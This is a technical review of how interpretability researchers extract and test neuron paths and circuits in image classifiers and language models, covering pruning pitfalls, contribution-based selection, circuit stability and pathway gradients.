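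$$\sum_{S \not\ni j} \frac{|S|!\,(N-|S|-1)!}{N!}\,\big(f(S \cup \{j\}) - f(S)\big)$$

which is the average change in output when j joins the others, over every order in which they could join. If j is inactive, its value is already zero, so adding it to S changes nothing. Every difference in the sum is zero, and so is the Shapley value. The proof depends entirely on using zero to stand for a missing neuron, a choice that Khakzar and colleagues state openly.

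### How pruning switches on an inactive neuron

Take a network with two neurons in each of two layers. On one image, F1 has the value 4 and F2 has the value 6. The next layer computes

$$G_1 = \text{ReLU}(F_2 - 0.5\,F_1) = 4, \qquad G_2 = \text{ReLU}(F_1 - F_2) = 0$$

and the class score is G1 + G2 = 4. The score comes from F2 through G1. F1 only lowers it, and G2 is inactive.

When F2 is removed, G1 receives −2 and switches off, while G2 receives 4 and switches on. The score is still 4, and it stays at 4 if G1 is removed too. The path {F1, G2} therefore reproduces the output exactly with half of the neurons, although neither F1 nor G2 raised the score on the original image.

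The path that did raise the score, {F2, G1}, gives a score of 6 when run alone, because F1 no longer lowers it. If the objective is to match the original score with two neurons, {F1, G2} is the better choice.

### A pruning rule built to fail, and gates that were not

To show that this can happen in a real network, Khakzar and colleagues wrote a greedy pruning rule that looks for irrelevant paths on purpose:

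1. Multiply each neuron's activation by the gradient of the output with respect to it, and take the absolute value. This estimates how much the output would change without the neuron.
2. Remove the neurons with the lowest scores, but skip those that score zero.
3. Recompute the scores and repeat until the path reaches the desired density.

Step 2 causes the problem because it protects inactive neurons until removing other neurons switches them on. An ordinary rule would remove the inactive neurons first. In a test on VGG-16 with 1,000 ImageNet images, keeping 10% of neurons produced paths in which about 69% of the neurons had been inactive on the original image.

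This result proves that the pruning objective permits such paths, but not that a sensible method would find them. The 69% figure also needs a baseline. A random tenth of the neurons would contain about the same share of inactive neurons as the whole network, and that share is already around half before training.

Learned gates are the fairer test because nobody designed them to fail. In the original method, Wang and colleagues started every gate at 1 without discussing the choice. With that setting, about 8% of the selected neurons had originally been inactive. When the gates started at random values between 0 and 1, the paths matched the originally active neurons much less closely.

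The toy network suggests why the choice matters so much. Lowering all gates in a layer by the same factor can't switch on a neuron in the next layer, because it scales the neuron's input sum without changing its sign (ignoring any added constant). With both gates at 0.5, F1 and F2 pass on 2 and 3, and G2 stays off. Unequal gates can reverse the sign. With gates of 0.9 and 0.4, F1 and F2 pass on 3.6 and 2.4, and G2 switches on before the optimiser takes its first step. The optimiser can then build a path through G2 as easily as through any other active neuron.

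When the gates start at 1, optimization begins from the original activation pattern and has only 30 updates to change it. Khakzar and colleagues found that the resulting paths still roughly contained the neurons with large contributions, which they say is why the 2018 study found meaningful paths. Their explanation is convincing, but the 8% may not carry over exactly, because they write the objective with a gate for every neuron, while Wang and colleagues used one per channel, and a channel is inactive only if it is zero at every position.

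### Selecting neurons by contribution

The remedy is to estimate how much each neuron contributed on the original image and keep the highest-ranked ones. Khakzar and colleagues propose two estimates. NeuronMCT (for "marginal contribution Taylor") uses the same score as the greedy rule, but computes it once on the intact network:

$$c_j = \left|\, a_j \,\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_j} \right|$$

Here a_j is the neuron's activation and f is the output. NeuronIntGrad uses Integrated Gradients and scales the neuron's whole layer, a, from zero up to its actual values:

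$$c_j = a_j \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(\alpha a)}{\partial a_j}\, d\alpha$$

They approximate the integral with 50 steps. The contributions in a layer add up to the difference between the actual output and the output with that layer set to zero. They use this property to justify ranking neurons from all layers in one list.

Applied to the toy network, the formulas give:

| Neuron | Value | Change in score if removed alone | NeuronMCT | NeuronIntGrad |
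|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 4 | +2 | 2 | −2 |
| F2 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| G1 | 4 | −4 | 4 | 4 |
| G2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both formulas correctly rank F2 and G1 highest. The third column shows that removing F2 has no effect, because G2 takes over. An exact removal test, though the more obvious approach, would therefore rate the most important neuron as useless. NeuronMCT is meant to approximate that test with less computation, but it gives the better answer here because a gradient leaves the on/off pattern unchanged.

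The exact Shapley value has the same weakness. F1 only lowers the score on this image, but its Shapley value is +1 because the average includes cases where F2 is missing and F1 activates G2.

NeuronMCT ignores the sign of a neuron's contribution, so it can select a neuron that strongly lowers the score, while NeuronIntGrad ranks such neurons last. Both methods multiply by the activation, which gives every inactive neuron a contribution of zero. Their paths therefore never contain inactive neurons, so counting inactive neurons can't show that the paths are right.

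### Generating images from a path

Khakzar and colleagues therefore looked at what the paths encode. They froze the weights, restricted the network to one path, and used gradient descent to generate an image that maximised the output. Adversarial noise can also produce a high output, so they used standard techniques that favour natural-looking images.

In one example, using a photograph of figs, the unrestricted network produced generic fig features. Restricting it to all the neurons active on the photograph produced something close to the photograph. The contribution-based paths, which kept only 2% of neurons, produced the figs without the rest of the scene. Paths from pruning produced images resembling noise, except for paths whose gates had started at 1.

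They also visualised each path's top neuron in the last convolutional layer for a photograph of a bird. The top neuron by contribution responded to the bird's eye, and the one from gates started at 1 responded to feathers. Those from the other pruning methods responded to features unrelated to the picture.

These examples fit the objection well, but they rest on judging a few images by eye. The reconstruction from all active neurons also shows that a list of neurons can reveal much about a photograph even if those neurons aren't critical to the prediction. This is because each neuron in a convolutional layer has a fixed position. A good reconstruction therefore shows that the path contains information about the object, but not how much the network relied on it.

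### When silence is evidence

The weakest premise is that a zero activation carries no evidence. A doctor may rule out a disease because a symptom is absent, and a classifier can also use the absence of a feature. Suppose the score for "Border Collie" is 5 minus three times the activation of a neuron that detects the snout of a Leonberger, another breed. On a picture of a collie, the neuron's activation is zero and the score is 5. If its average activation over all dog pictures is 1, replacing the zero with this average lowers the score to 2. The zero activation therefore adds 3 points relative to the average, although it adds nothing relative to a baseline of zero.

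In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) found that trained networks use absence in this way. For each channel or neuron in the last layer before the classifier, they took the 100 images that activated it most and pasted a small patch into a corner of each. Some patches were random, and others came from images that most suppressed that channel or neuron.

| Network | No patch | Random patch | Suppressing patch |
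|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 0.94 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.03 |

The random patches control for the damage that any pasted square does, so the further drop shows active suppression. In the cases examined, channels that responded to one class were often suppressed by features of closely related classes. For example, Leonberger features suppressed a channel for Border Collies. The evidence that the absence of such features helps to tell breeds apart is mostly visual.

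In a separate experiment with skin-lesion images, Hesse and colleagues added a coloured patch to every benign lesion in the training set and to no malignant one. The trained network then recognised only 4% of benign lesions without a patch, so it treated the missing patch as a sign of cancer. Training it to ignore the patch as evidence for "benign" raised this share to 66%, but the network recognised only 17% of malignant lesions with a patch. Training it to ignore the patch for both answers raised the shares to 74% of benign lesions without a patch and 43% of malignant lesions with one.

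The lemma is correct but narrower than the premise it supports. It shows that an inactive neuron contributes nothing relative to a baseline of zero, which is the wrong baseline when the neuron's inactivity helps distinguish between classes. NNSlicer can in principle detect such inactivity because it measures departures from each neuron's average, while NeuronMCT and NeuronIntGrad cannot.

However, an inactive neuron can serve as evidence only if it stays inactive. In the toy network, pruning activates G2, which was inactive on the original image. The objection therefore still applies to neurons that pruning activates, but finding an originally inactive neuron in a path doesn't prove a mistake.

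### Subnetworks that do better than the network

Recent papers usually call a selected subnetwork a circuit and study vision transformers or language models more often than convolutional networks. Many transformers use activation functions that rarely output exactly zero, so researchers can't count inactive neurons in the same way. A search for a working subnetwork may still build a computation that the full network doesn't perform.

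*Certified Circuits* tests class circuits in a ResNet-101 by keeping the selected channels, setting the others to zero, and measuring accuracy on images of the class. On ordinary ImageNet images, the circuits reached 95%, compared with 78% for the full network. On ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that standard classifiers tend to get wrong, they reached 94%, compared with 7%. The paper interprets this as the circuits capturing the concept better. But these figures can't establish that a path explains a prediction, because a circuit that recognises images the network misclassifies is not reproducing the network's decisions, and the score doesn't count false alarms on images of other classes.

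Language models provide starker cases. In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) re-examined the pruning method of *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, which used learned masks and had found smaller circuits than ranking by contribution did. The original task was to continue a sentence with "he" or "she" to match a name. Drori added a nonsense version in which the right answer was "is" for male names and "when" for female ones. Pruning found a circuit for the nonsense task that was more than 95% accurate with about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for the real task. Some nodes also responded to different things in the pruned model than in the original.

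Drori cites earlier work in which masks alone made vision models with random weights perform well. A similar control for routing paths would be to run the optimiser for a class that the network did not predict. If it found a path as easily as for the predicted class, finding a path would provide little information about the prediction.

Even a search for a real ability may have more than one answer. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied how GPT-2, a small language model, chooses the right one of two names to complete a sentence. After finding one circuit for this task, they searched for another while penalising overlap with the first. Both circuits performed the task perfectly with about 4% of the connections each, but their Jaccard coefficient, a measure of overlap, was only 0.041.

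They conclude that several real mechanisms coexist, but their own removal test complicates this reading. When they removed either circuit, the rest of the network chose the right name about 46% of the time, no better than guessing, even though it still contained more than 90% of the other circuit. Either the few shared connections are essential, or a circuit that works alone works differently alongside the network's other connections.

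### Tests that go beyond matching the output

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) proposes a stricter test than complete removal. If the parts outside a path don't matter, partly removing them should also be harmless. According to the paper, ordinary learned masks would be very unlikely to pass, because their training only ever removes parts completely.

The toy network shows how the test can expose a false path. The path {F1, G2} leaves out F2 and G1. The score is 4 whether both are present or both are removed. At half strength, F2 passes on 3, G1 passes on 0.5 and G2 is 1, so the score drops to 1.5. For the path {F2, G1}, removing the other two neurons halfway and then completely raises the score from 4 to 5 to 6. This path reproduces the original score less closely, but the score changes steadily as the other neurons are removed.

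In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) use proofs instead of samples to check how closely a circuit matches its vision network. They join the two into one larger network and use verification software to bound the difference between their outputs. The guarantee can cover every image within a small distance of a given one, or every value that the removed parts could take across those images. They report that circuits tested only on samples stopped agreeing with the network after even tiny changes. The verification software currently limits this approach to small networks.

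Proving that a circuit agrees with the network still doesn't identify a single path. In one of their examples, six units combine to output the input x₂. One unit equals x₂ by itself, but two others, x₁ and "exactly one of x₁ and x₂", also produce it together. The pair fails if either unit is removed, so both circuits are minimal in the sense that neither has a unit to spare.

Much also depends on what replaces the removed signals. Setting them to zero can push later layers into a state that never occurred in training. Żukowska and colleagues reduce this risk by using object-free images instead. On vision transformers, their pruning matched the accuracy of a ranking by integrated gradients with about a tenth as many connections. The comparison scores circuits on how well they preserve the class prediction, which is close to what the pruning optimises, so it doesn't refute the case for contribution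 scores.

Their intervention on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, is better evidence. A word written on a picture can make CLIP name the wrong object. They found the circuit that carried this effect, estimated how the writing changed its signals, and subtracted that change. When the writing was large, this cut the attack's success rate from 39.1% to 2.8%, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 57.0% to 55.8%. Intervening on random circuits of the same size did not have this effect.

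For convolutional networks, *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) provides a removal test with the control that the 2018 experiment lacked. Removing the neurons in a concept's circuit from ResNets lowered the output scores by 8.67%, compared with 2.35% for the same number of random neurons and 1.74% for neurons outside the circuit. The circuits therefore contain neurons that matter more than most, although the study didn't choose random neurons that were as active as those in the circuit.

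The strongest defense of learned masks is Zhang's experiment deleting and restoring weights in a vision transformer. Restoring the weights in each class's own circuit reversed 93% of the total drop in the classes' log-probabilities, while restoring those in other classes' circuits or random nodes reversed at most 42%. Accuracy on American alligators fell from 92% to 48% after the deletion and returned to 92% when Zhang restored the alligator circuit.

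The restored weights had their original values, so this success is hard to attribute to a new computation created by the mask. Zhang also checked for false alarms and found that restoring weights chosen by their signed gradients in the pruned model raised the share of other classes' images assigned to the class under repair by 60 to 88 percentage points.

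## How far a path changes with the settings, the image and the training run

Tracing the same image through the same network twice gives the same effective path, because the procedure is deterministic. But a path that explains a prediction should also stay much the same when something with little bearing on the prediction changes, such as a slight shift in the threshold or some noise in the image.

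### The coverage threshold

Raising θ only adds to an effective path, because the ranking of each neuron's inputs stays the same and a higher target just adds inputs from further down the ranking. The path at θ = 0.3 therefore lies inside the path at θ = 1.0. Qiu and colleagues found that the smaller path was about a tenth the size of the larger one, so the Jaccard coefficient of the two is about 0.1.

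Detection changed far less. In their test with the Carlini-Wagner attack, it was almost equally good at any θ from 0.5 to 1.0 and slightly worse at 0.3. They chose 0.5 to save storage and time. On AlexNet, detection was also as accurate when they described a path by its filter weights instead of its connections, although connections at many positions share one weight. Good detection is therefore weak evidence that a particular choice of path is right.

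In Ptolemy, Gan and colleagues measured a detection accuracy of 0.86 at θ = 0.1, 0.94 at 0.5 and 0.91 at 0.9. Accuracy could rise between 0.1 and 0.5 because a higher θ puts more neurons on the path, which makes an attack more likely to change it. For example, suppose an attack swaps each neuron on an image's path for a random one with probability 0.2. It would leave a path of 10 neurons unchanged about one time in nine, but would almost always change a path of 100.

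The overlap between larger class paths has the opposite effect, and Gan and colleagues blame it for the drop at 0.9. In the same example, the image's similarity is 0.82 if the class path covers 10% of the network and 0.90 if it covers half. The higher score is harder to tell from a normal image's score near 1.

Qiu and colleagues may have seen no such drop because their detector weights each layer separately and can rely on the layers where class paths stay distinct. The peak in Ptolemy is also based on only three values of θ, and the drop after 0.5 is small.

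### Different methods on the same image

Khakzar and colleagues compared the paths that several methods found in VGG-16 for the same 1,000 ImageNet images, with each path keeping 10% of the neurons. The gates' starting value also affected these results. When the paths kept 20% or 1% of the neurons instead, the only pruning-based paths that overlapped with the contribution-based ones came from gates that started at 1.

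Two random paths of this density would have a Jaccard coefficient of about 0.05. If half of all neurons were active and both methods chose at random among the active ones, the coefficient would be 0.11. The overlap must exceed 0.11 to show that two methods agree on more than which neurons are active.

The two contribution-based methods, NeuronMCT and NeuronIntGrad, agreed more in later layers than in earlier ones. Their formulas may explain this. The class score is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's values, so at that layer both methods multiply each neuron's value by its weight, and they differ only because NeuronMCT ignores the sign. In earlier layers, NeuronIntGrad averages the gradient as it scales a layer's values up from zero, while NeuronMCT uses only the gradient at the layer's actual values. These gradients can differ because biases in later layers can switch neurons on or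 off during the scaling. Claims about the early part of a path therefore need checking with a second method more than claims about the late part do.

The choice of method also affects which circuits are found in language models. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) varied how a standard search scores connections and combines the scores over many prompts. On a small Llama model, some of the resulting circuits had a Jaccard coefficient below 0.1 with the most typical circuit.

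The lowest value, 0.071, is weak evidence because neither circuit captured the model's behaviour. The task was to pick the right one of two names, and both circuits disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts. They had nine and six connections and shared one. A value of 0.086 on another task, naming a year later than a given one, is better evidence. Those circuits had 10 and 28 connections and shared three, and each matched the full model on about 80% of prompts. However, because they differed in size, the coefficient could not have exceeded 0.36.

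### Small changes to the image

A detector that relies on the path will miss an attack if the path stays the same when an attacker alters the image, and will raise false alarms if the path also changes when a camera adds noise or a program compresses the file. Gan and colleagues count noise and compression as adversarial when they cause a wrong prediction, so the false alarms would come from the many cases where the prediction stays right.

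A small change in neurons' contributions can greatly change the effective path. In the earlier example, neurons H1 to H4 contribute 5, 3, 1.5 and 0.5 to a class score of 10. With θ set to 0.8, the target is 8, which H1 and H2 reach exactly. If noise lowers H2's contribution to 2.9 and raises H3's to 1.6, the score is still 10, but H1 and H2 together reach only 7.9, so H3 joins the path. The trace then follows H3 back through every earlier layer, so a shift of 0.1 adds a whole branch. This can happen even if the noise doesn't switch any neuron on or off.

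If the object in an image moves 16 pixels to the right, the channels in the last convolutional block of VGG-16 detect the same features one position further right. A path of individual neurons may then have little in common with the old one, while a path of whole channels would hardly change. The image's similarity to its class path may stay high with either kind of path, because the class path combines training images with the object in many places. A detector that uses this similarity can therefore be stable even when the path isn't, so the stability of each needs to be measured separately.

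A suitable experiment would apply noise, shifts, rotations and compression at several strengths to correctly classified test images, and keep the images whose prediction stays the same. For each image, it would record the Jaccard coefficient between the old and new paths and the change in image-class similarity, layer by layer. It would then take the same measurements for attacks that change the pixels by the same total amount. A successful attack changes the class from which the trace starts, and this alone alters the path. Tracing the original class on the attacked image as well would separate this effect from changes deeper in the network.

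*Certified Circuits* selected a set of channels, or circuit, for each class in a ResNet-101, using ordinary ImageNet photographs. It then repeated the selection on blurred photographs and on three collections of unusual images. Circuits with the paper's stability guarantee generally overlapped more with their re-selected versions than circuits from plain ranking did. However, the comparison used the circuit size where the paper's method had its largest advantage in accuracy. Each circuit was also based on many images, so the result doesn't show how much blur changes the path of one image.

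The guarantee requires a lot of data. The main experiments used 50 images per class and guaranteed that a circuit would stay the same if one image changed. Extending the guarantee to 59 changed images meant randomly deleting 99% of the images in each run, which left almost none of the 50 and reduced accuracy. With 1,000 images per class, about ten remained in each run, and the circuits still outperformed plain ranking.

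### During training and between training runs

Qiu and colleagues extracted class paths from a ResNet at several stages of training and described three phases. In the first, path density stayed constant while the paths of different classes became more alike. In the second, density fell rapidly, and the overlap between classes stayed about the same measured in connections but fell measured in weights. In the third, the density of connections stopped falling and the density of weights rose slightly, while the overlap in weights kept falling. They interpret the phases as memorising the data, compressing the network and specialising by class.

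The third phase is the best evidence for specialisation, because the overlap fell even though the density of weights rose, which should have increased the overlap. In the second phase, the falling density could partly explain the falling overlap, since sparser paths overlap less by chance. However, class paths include only correctly classified images, so more images enter each union as accuracy improves, which could account for some of the rise in density.

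These phases describe how paths develop within a network. They don't show whether a second network, trained from different random starting weights, would have similar paths. Comparing two networks is difficult because the order of channels in a layer is arbitrary. Channel 17 might respond to fur in one network and to wheels in the other. Shuffling a single network's channels, along with their weights, would leave every prediction unchanged, but a path that keeps 13.5% of the channels would have a Jaccard coefficient of about 0.07 with its shuffled version, which is the chance level.

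A comparison across training runs therefore has to match the channels first:

1. Run both networks on the same images, and correlate the activations of each channel in one network with those of every channel in the same layer of the other.
2. Pair the channels one to one so that the total correlation is as high as possible.
3. Extract the paths of new images in both networks, translate one set of paths into the other network's numbering, and compute the overlap.

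Random paths of the same density, translated in the same way, would serve as the baseline. If many channels had no good counterpart, a low overlap could mean either that the networks had learned different features or that they route similar features differently.

Networks can also be compared without matching, by computing the overlap between every pair of class paths in each network and checking whether the same pairs rank highest. In LeNet, for example, the digits 5 and 8 had the most similar paths. If they also ranked highest in ten retrained networks, the similarity would probably come from the digits and not from one training run.

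### Whether there is only one path to find

Several subnetworks of one trained network may pass the same test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough for them to test every subnetwork. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, had learned to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs was 1. In that network they found 85 subnetworks that did this perfectly. On average, each subnetwork could be interpreted as a combination of logic gates in 536 different ways.

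Increasing the width of the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations, counting each interpretation of each subnetwork, from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one explanation. These counts are inflated because a subnetwork with one harmless extra connection counts as a separate one, but preferring the sparsest subnetworks still left more than one explanation.

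A larger network, trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, had 3,209 working subnetworks in its last few layers alone. But small networks trained on several tasks at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four tasks. A classifier with 1,000 classes may also have less spare capacity for alternatives, but this hasn't been tested.

Backward tracing avoids this ambiguity only by using a fixed rule, which returns one path for a given θ. Other paths through the network may also account for the prediction.

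Most recent measurements of reproducibility come from language models. Méloux and colleagues repeated their search on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B with different sets of prompts:

| Change to the prompts | Average Jaccard coefficient | Prompts on which circuit and model disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Random resampling, with repeats | 0.561 | 44% |
| New prompts from the same source | 0.790 | 30% |
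| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 15% |

They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if it averages at least 0.8 under resampling, well above the 0.561 they measured. They point out that unstable results don't prove that several valid circuits exist, because noisy estimates can also cause instability. To measure how much the search's approximations add to the natural variation between prompts, they separately calculated the exact effect of each connection in GPT-2 small for each prompt. Even with exact effects, the standard deviation was often about half the mean, and the usual gradient-based approximation often raised it above the mean. Better estimates would therefore remove only part of the variation.

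*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) found both kinds of variation in GPT-2 and Pythia models. An improved scoring method gave more consistent circuits across samples of 1,000 prompts, without making them less faithful. But different sentence templates activated distinct circuits, so some of the variation reflected real differences in what the model did. The groups that Xie and colleagues found within a class of images may reflect similar differences.

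It is less clear whether different circuits for the same task are interchangeable. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) concludes that they are, based on tests of Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) concludes the opposite for its circuits in GPT-2 small. Both may be right, because the first study varied the prompts and the second varied the analyst's choices.

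Sometimes the variation doesn't matter for the intended use. In *CircuitSteer* (2026), circuits from two samples of examples had a Jaccard coefficient of only 0.58 to 0.77. The directions computed from them to change a language model's behaviour were still nearly identical, because averaging over many features had removed most of the difference.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in three families of language models. Alternative groups sufficient to produce the answer were common when the model was unsure and less so when it was confident. If the same holds for image classifiers, paths would be least unique for borderline images, where an explanation or a warning would be most useful.

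*Certified Circuits* reports an average overlap of 0.973 between the ResNet circuits found in 40 repetitions. The repetitions used the same trained network and images, and differed only in which images the procedure randomly deleted. With 1,000 deletions per repetition, the standard error of a neuron's selection rate near the cut-off is about 0.7 percentage points, so close agreement is unsurprising.

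To test whether a path is unique, researchers could adapt the search that Chen, Jin and colleagues used on GPT-2. After learning gates for an image in VGG-16, they would learn a second set with a penalty for reusing the same channels. If the second path also preserved the prediction, removing each path in turn from the full network would show whether the prediction depended on either.

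## Explaining a single prediction with its path

The path of one image is a list of channels or neurons, and people can learn little from it until they connect it with things visible in a picture. Researchers do this by looking for other images with similar paths or by mapping the path back to pixels.

### Grouping the images of a class by their gates

Wang and colleagues grouped the images of each class by their gate vectors. Besides the side views and the anglers, the tench class had a group of hard cases in which the fish had an unusual position or size, including one photograph turned on its side. The bald eagles split into close-ups of heads, single birds perched against a clear background, and one photograph of two eagles on a distant tree. An image's group shows which other pictures of the class have similar paths, and an odd group can point to pictures that are hard to classify.

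For each of the 100 classes, four crowd workers saw the top three clusters from two methods and chose the more consistent grouping.

| Gates compared with | Preferred the gates | Preferred the alternative | No difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations of the last pooling layer | 52% | 22% | 26% |
| Gates of the Feedback network | 38% | 35% | 27% |

With 400 judgments, the preference over activations is far too large to be chance. The second row is about 152 votes to 140, effectively a tie, although the channel gates are a much more compact description.

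The comparison with activations favours the gates in one respect, because the gates cover all thirteen convolutional layers, while the activations come from the end of the network, where much of the information about position and layout has been lost. Averaging each channel's activation in every layer would give a vector of the same length as the gate vector, without any optimisation. If workers liked the groups made from these averages as much as those made from the gates, the gates would add nothing to this kind of explanation.

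### The gradient of a path

Khakzar and colleagues use the gradient to find which parts of a picture supported the prediction, which a group of similar images doesn't show. The gradient measures how much the class score changes when each pixel changes slightly. They select a path by neuron contribution, hold every neuron outside it at its value on the original image, and let only the path neurons respond to changes in the pixels. They call the resulting gradient the pathway gradient.

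A small network from *Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks* shows what freezing does. It has two inputs, two neurons in its first layer and one in its second:

$$A = \text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1), \quad B = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 4), \quad C = \text{ReLU}(A - B + 2), \quad y = C - 1$$

For the input x₁ = 1, x₂ = 4, the values are A = 3, B = 1 and C = 4, and the score y is 3. NeuronMCT ranks C and A above B, so a two-neuron path contains A and C. With B frozen at 1, the score becomes x₂ − x₁, so the pathway gradient is −1 for x₁ and +1 for x₂.

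This formula holds until a path neuron switches off. Let z be a path neuron's sum before the ReLU, and ∇z the gradient of that sum with respect to the input. Moving the input by δ changes z by ∇z·δ, which is never larger in size than ‖∇z‖‖δ‖. The sum therefore cannot reach zero until the input has moved by at least |z|/‖∇z‖. Taking the smallest such distance over the path gives the radius of a ball in which the frozen model is exactly linear:

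$$r = \min_{j \in \text{path}} \frac{|z_j|}{\lVert \nabla z_j \rVert}$$

In the example, the distance is 3/√2 ≈ 2.12 for A and 4/√2 ≈ 2.83 for C, so the radius is 2.12. Selecting neurons by contribution never picks an inactive one, so every path neuron has a positive z and the radius is always positive. Khakzar and colleagues cite this local linearity as the reason to trust the gradient, which is constant throughout the ball.

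But the guarantee is weak because it applies only to the frozen model. Suppose x₂ rises from 4 to 4.5. The frozen model's score rises from 3 to 3.5, but in the real network B rises by the same amount as A and cancels the gain, so the score stays at 3. The real network is also linear here, within a radius of 0.71, which is the distance to B's boundary. Local linearity isn't special to paths, since any ReLU network is linear in some ball around an image unless a neuron's sum is exactly zero.

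Freezing enlarged the ball in this example, but the ball can still be tiny in a large network. VGG-16 has about 13 million neurons, so a path that keeps 10% of them has over a million boundaries, and the nearest one sets the radius. A single neuron with z = 0.001 and a gradient of length 1 would limit the radius to 0.001. VGG-16 also uses max pooling, which passes on only the largest value in each small patch. This adds boundaries where a different value becomes the largest, and the formula omits them. Khakzar and colleagues prove that the radius is positive but do not report its size.

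The experiments are better evidence for the method than the theorem is. In a randomisation test on ResNet-50, Khakzar and colleagues replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the last to the first. A map that barely changes during this test cannot explain what the network learned. Some older methods produce such maps, but the pathway gradient's maps changed as they should.

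The pixel-removal test deletes the least important pixels first and measures how much the output changes. The retraining test deletes the most important 10% to 90% of pixels from the images and trains a new network on what remains. If the new network still classifies well, the deleted pixels were not essential. Both tests give an area under a curve, and a lower area is better.

| Method | Pixel removal, ImageNet | Retraining, CIFAR-10 | Retraining, bird photographs |
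|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient | 0.046 | 0.728 | 0.269 |
| Integrated Gradients on pixels | 0.041 | 0.741 | 0.242 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.009 | 0.584 | 0.096 |
| Pathway gradient, NeuronMCT | 0.010 | 0.580 | 0.117 |
| Pathway gradient, NeuronIntGrad | 0.010 | 0.574 | 0.099 |
| Pathway gradient, NeuronIntGrad, smoothed | 0.009 | 0.524 | 0.090 |

Selecting a path works much better than using the ordinary gradient, which passes through every active neuron. Khakzar and colleagues suggest that a neuron represents a group of related pixels, such as those of one object, whereas methods that score pixels one at a time ignore these relations.

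But the unsmoothed pathway gradient does only about as well as Grad-CAM, which weights the channels of the last convolutional layer by their gradients and needs no path. Its advantage is detail, because it scores single pixels while Grad-CAM produces a coarse heat map. The gain from smoothing suggests that the retraining test partly rewards smooth maps. The table also has no row for the same number of active neurons chosen at random, which would show how much of the improvement comes from choosing the right neurons.

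### A linear model from the chosen units

*Pathwise Explanation* builds its linear model from the chains that run entirely through chosen units. It multiplies the weights along each chain, then sums the products for all chains from a pixel to get that pixel's weight. In the small network with A and C chosen, this again gives −x₁ + x₂. The two methods give the same linear model whenever they choose the same units, because freezing a neuron blocks exactly the chains that run through it. They differ in how they choose units and in what they display. *Pathwise Explanation* multiplies each weight by the pixel's value, so its map shows how much each pixel contributes to the score.

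It chooses units one layer at a time, starting from the last hidden layer:

1. Multiply each unit's value by its weight towards every class.
2. Turn these products into shares that add up to 1 across the classes, using the softmax formula.
3. Keep the units with the largest shares for the class of interest, up to a maximum number called the width. Drop any unit whose share is below one divided by the number of classes.
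4. Move one layer down and repeat, counting only the influence that passes through units already chosen. Stop after a set number of layers, called the depth.

If the selection stops before the first layer, the method uses all active units in the layers below.

The paper argues that a model of the whole network mixes evidence for and against the prediction. In the small network, the full formula near the input is y = 5 − 2x₁, which does not contain x₂. Choosing only A and C reveals that x₂ supported the positive class. This is useful, but B's opposing contribution is also part of the computation. A reader who used the path's formula to predict the score would wrongly expect it to rise with x₂.

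The paper tests its maps by insertion and deletion. Insertion adds pixels to a blank image, starting with the most important, and deletion removes pixels from the original image in the same order. A good map makes the class score rise quickly under insertion and fall quickly under deletion. The table compares the method with the best of six alternatives, which include Integrated Gradients and a variant of Grad-CAM.

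| Network and images | Insertion (higher is better) | Best alternative | Deletion (lower is better) | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, ten ImageNet classes | 0.936 | 0.928 | 0.179 | 0.168 |
| ResNet-18, ten ImageNet classes | 0.805 | 0.762 | 0.179 | 0.172 |
| Small network, CIFAR-10 | 0.833 | 0.790 | 0.239 | 0.142 |

The method scores best on insertion for all three networks but never on deletion. Its maps highlight pixels that are enough to produce the class, but other methods are better at finding pixels the prediction needs. The lead on VGG-16 is small, and the scores depend on the width and depth, so a fair comparison would choose both beforehand using separate images.

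A single prediction can have several paths. Starting from one unit in the last hidden layer at a time produced one map that highlighted a fox's eyes and another that highlighted its ear. On a picture of two huskies, separate paths highlighted the left dog and the right dog. Paths can also explain a wrong prediction. VGG-16 labelled a picture of a mantis as "prison", with "mantis" in second place. The path for "mantis" highlighted the insect, while the path for "prison" highlighted a background that resembled bars. These maps suggest that the background may have caused the error, which one could test by replacing it.

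In two late layers of VGG-16, the method selected some units for most images of a class and others almost never. The frequently selected units differed between classes, even between huskies and red foxes. The upper part of such a path may therefore reflect the class more than the individual image, and much of the image-specific information would have to come from the lower layers.

### Adding up the contributions of chains

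The methods so far describe the network near one image. Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, instead follow the score as the input changes gradually from a baseline, such as a black image, to the actual image. Let x′ be the baseline and x the image, and let α run from 0 to 1 along the straight line between them. For a chain p that starts at input x_p and passes through neurons a₁ to a_L, the contribution is

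$$C_p = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial a_L}{\partial a_{L-1}} \cdots \frac{\partial a_2}{\partial a_1}\,\frac{\partial a_1}{\partial x_p}\,(x_p - x'_p)\; d\alpha$$

where a_L is the class score. Each fraction is the effect of one neuron on the next, measured at the current point on the line.

The contributions of all chains add up to the difference between the image's score and the baseline's score. This difference is the integral of the score's rate of change along the line, and by the chain rule of calculus, that rate is a sum with one term per chain. Each chain's contribution is the integral of its term.

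In a ReLU network, where one inactive neuron blocks a whole chain, the contribution is simply the product of the chain's weights, times the change in its input, times the share of the line on which the whole chain is active. In the small network with a baseline of zero, A and C are active along the entire line, but B becomes active only in its last fifth:

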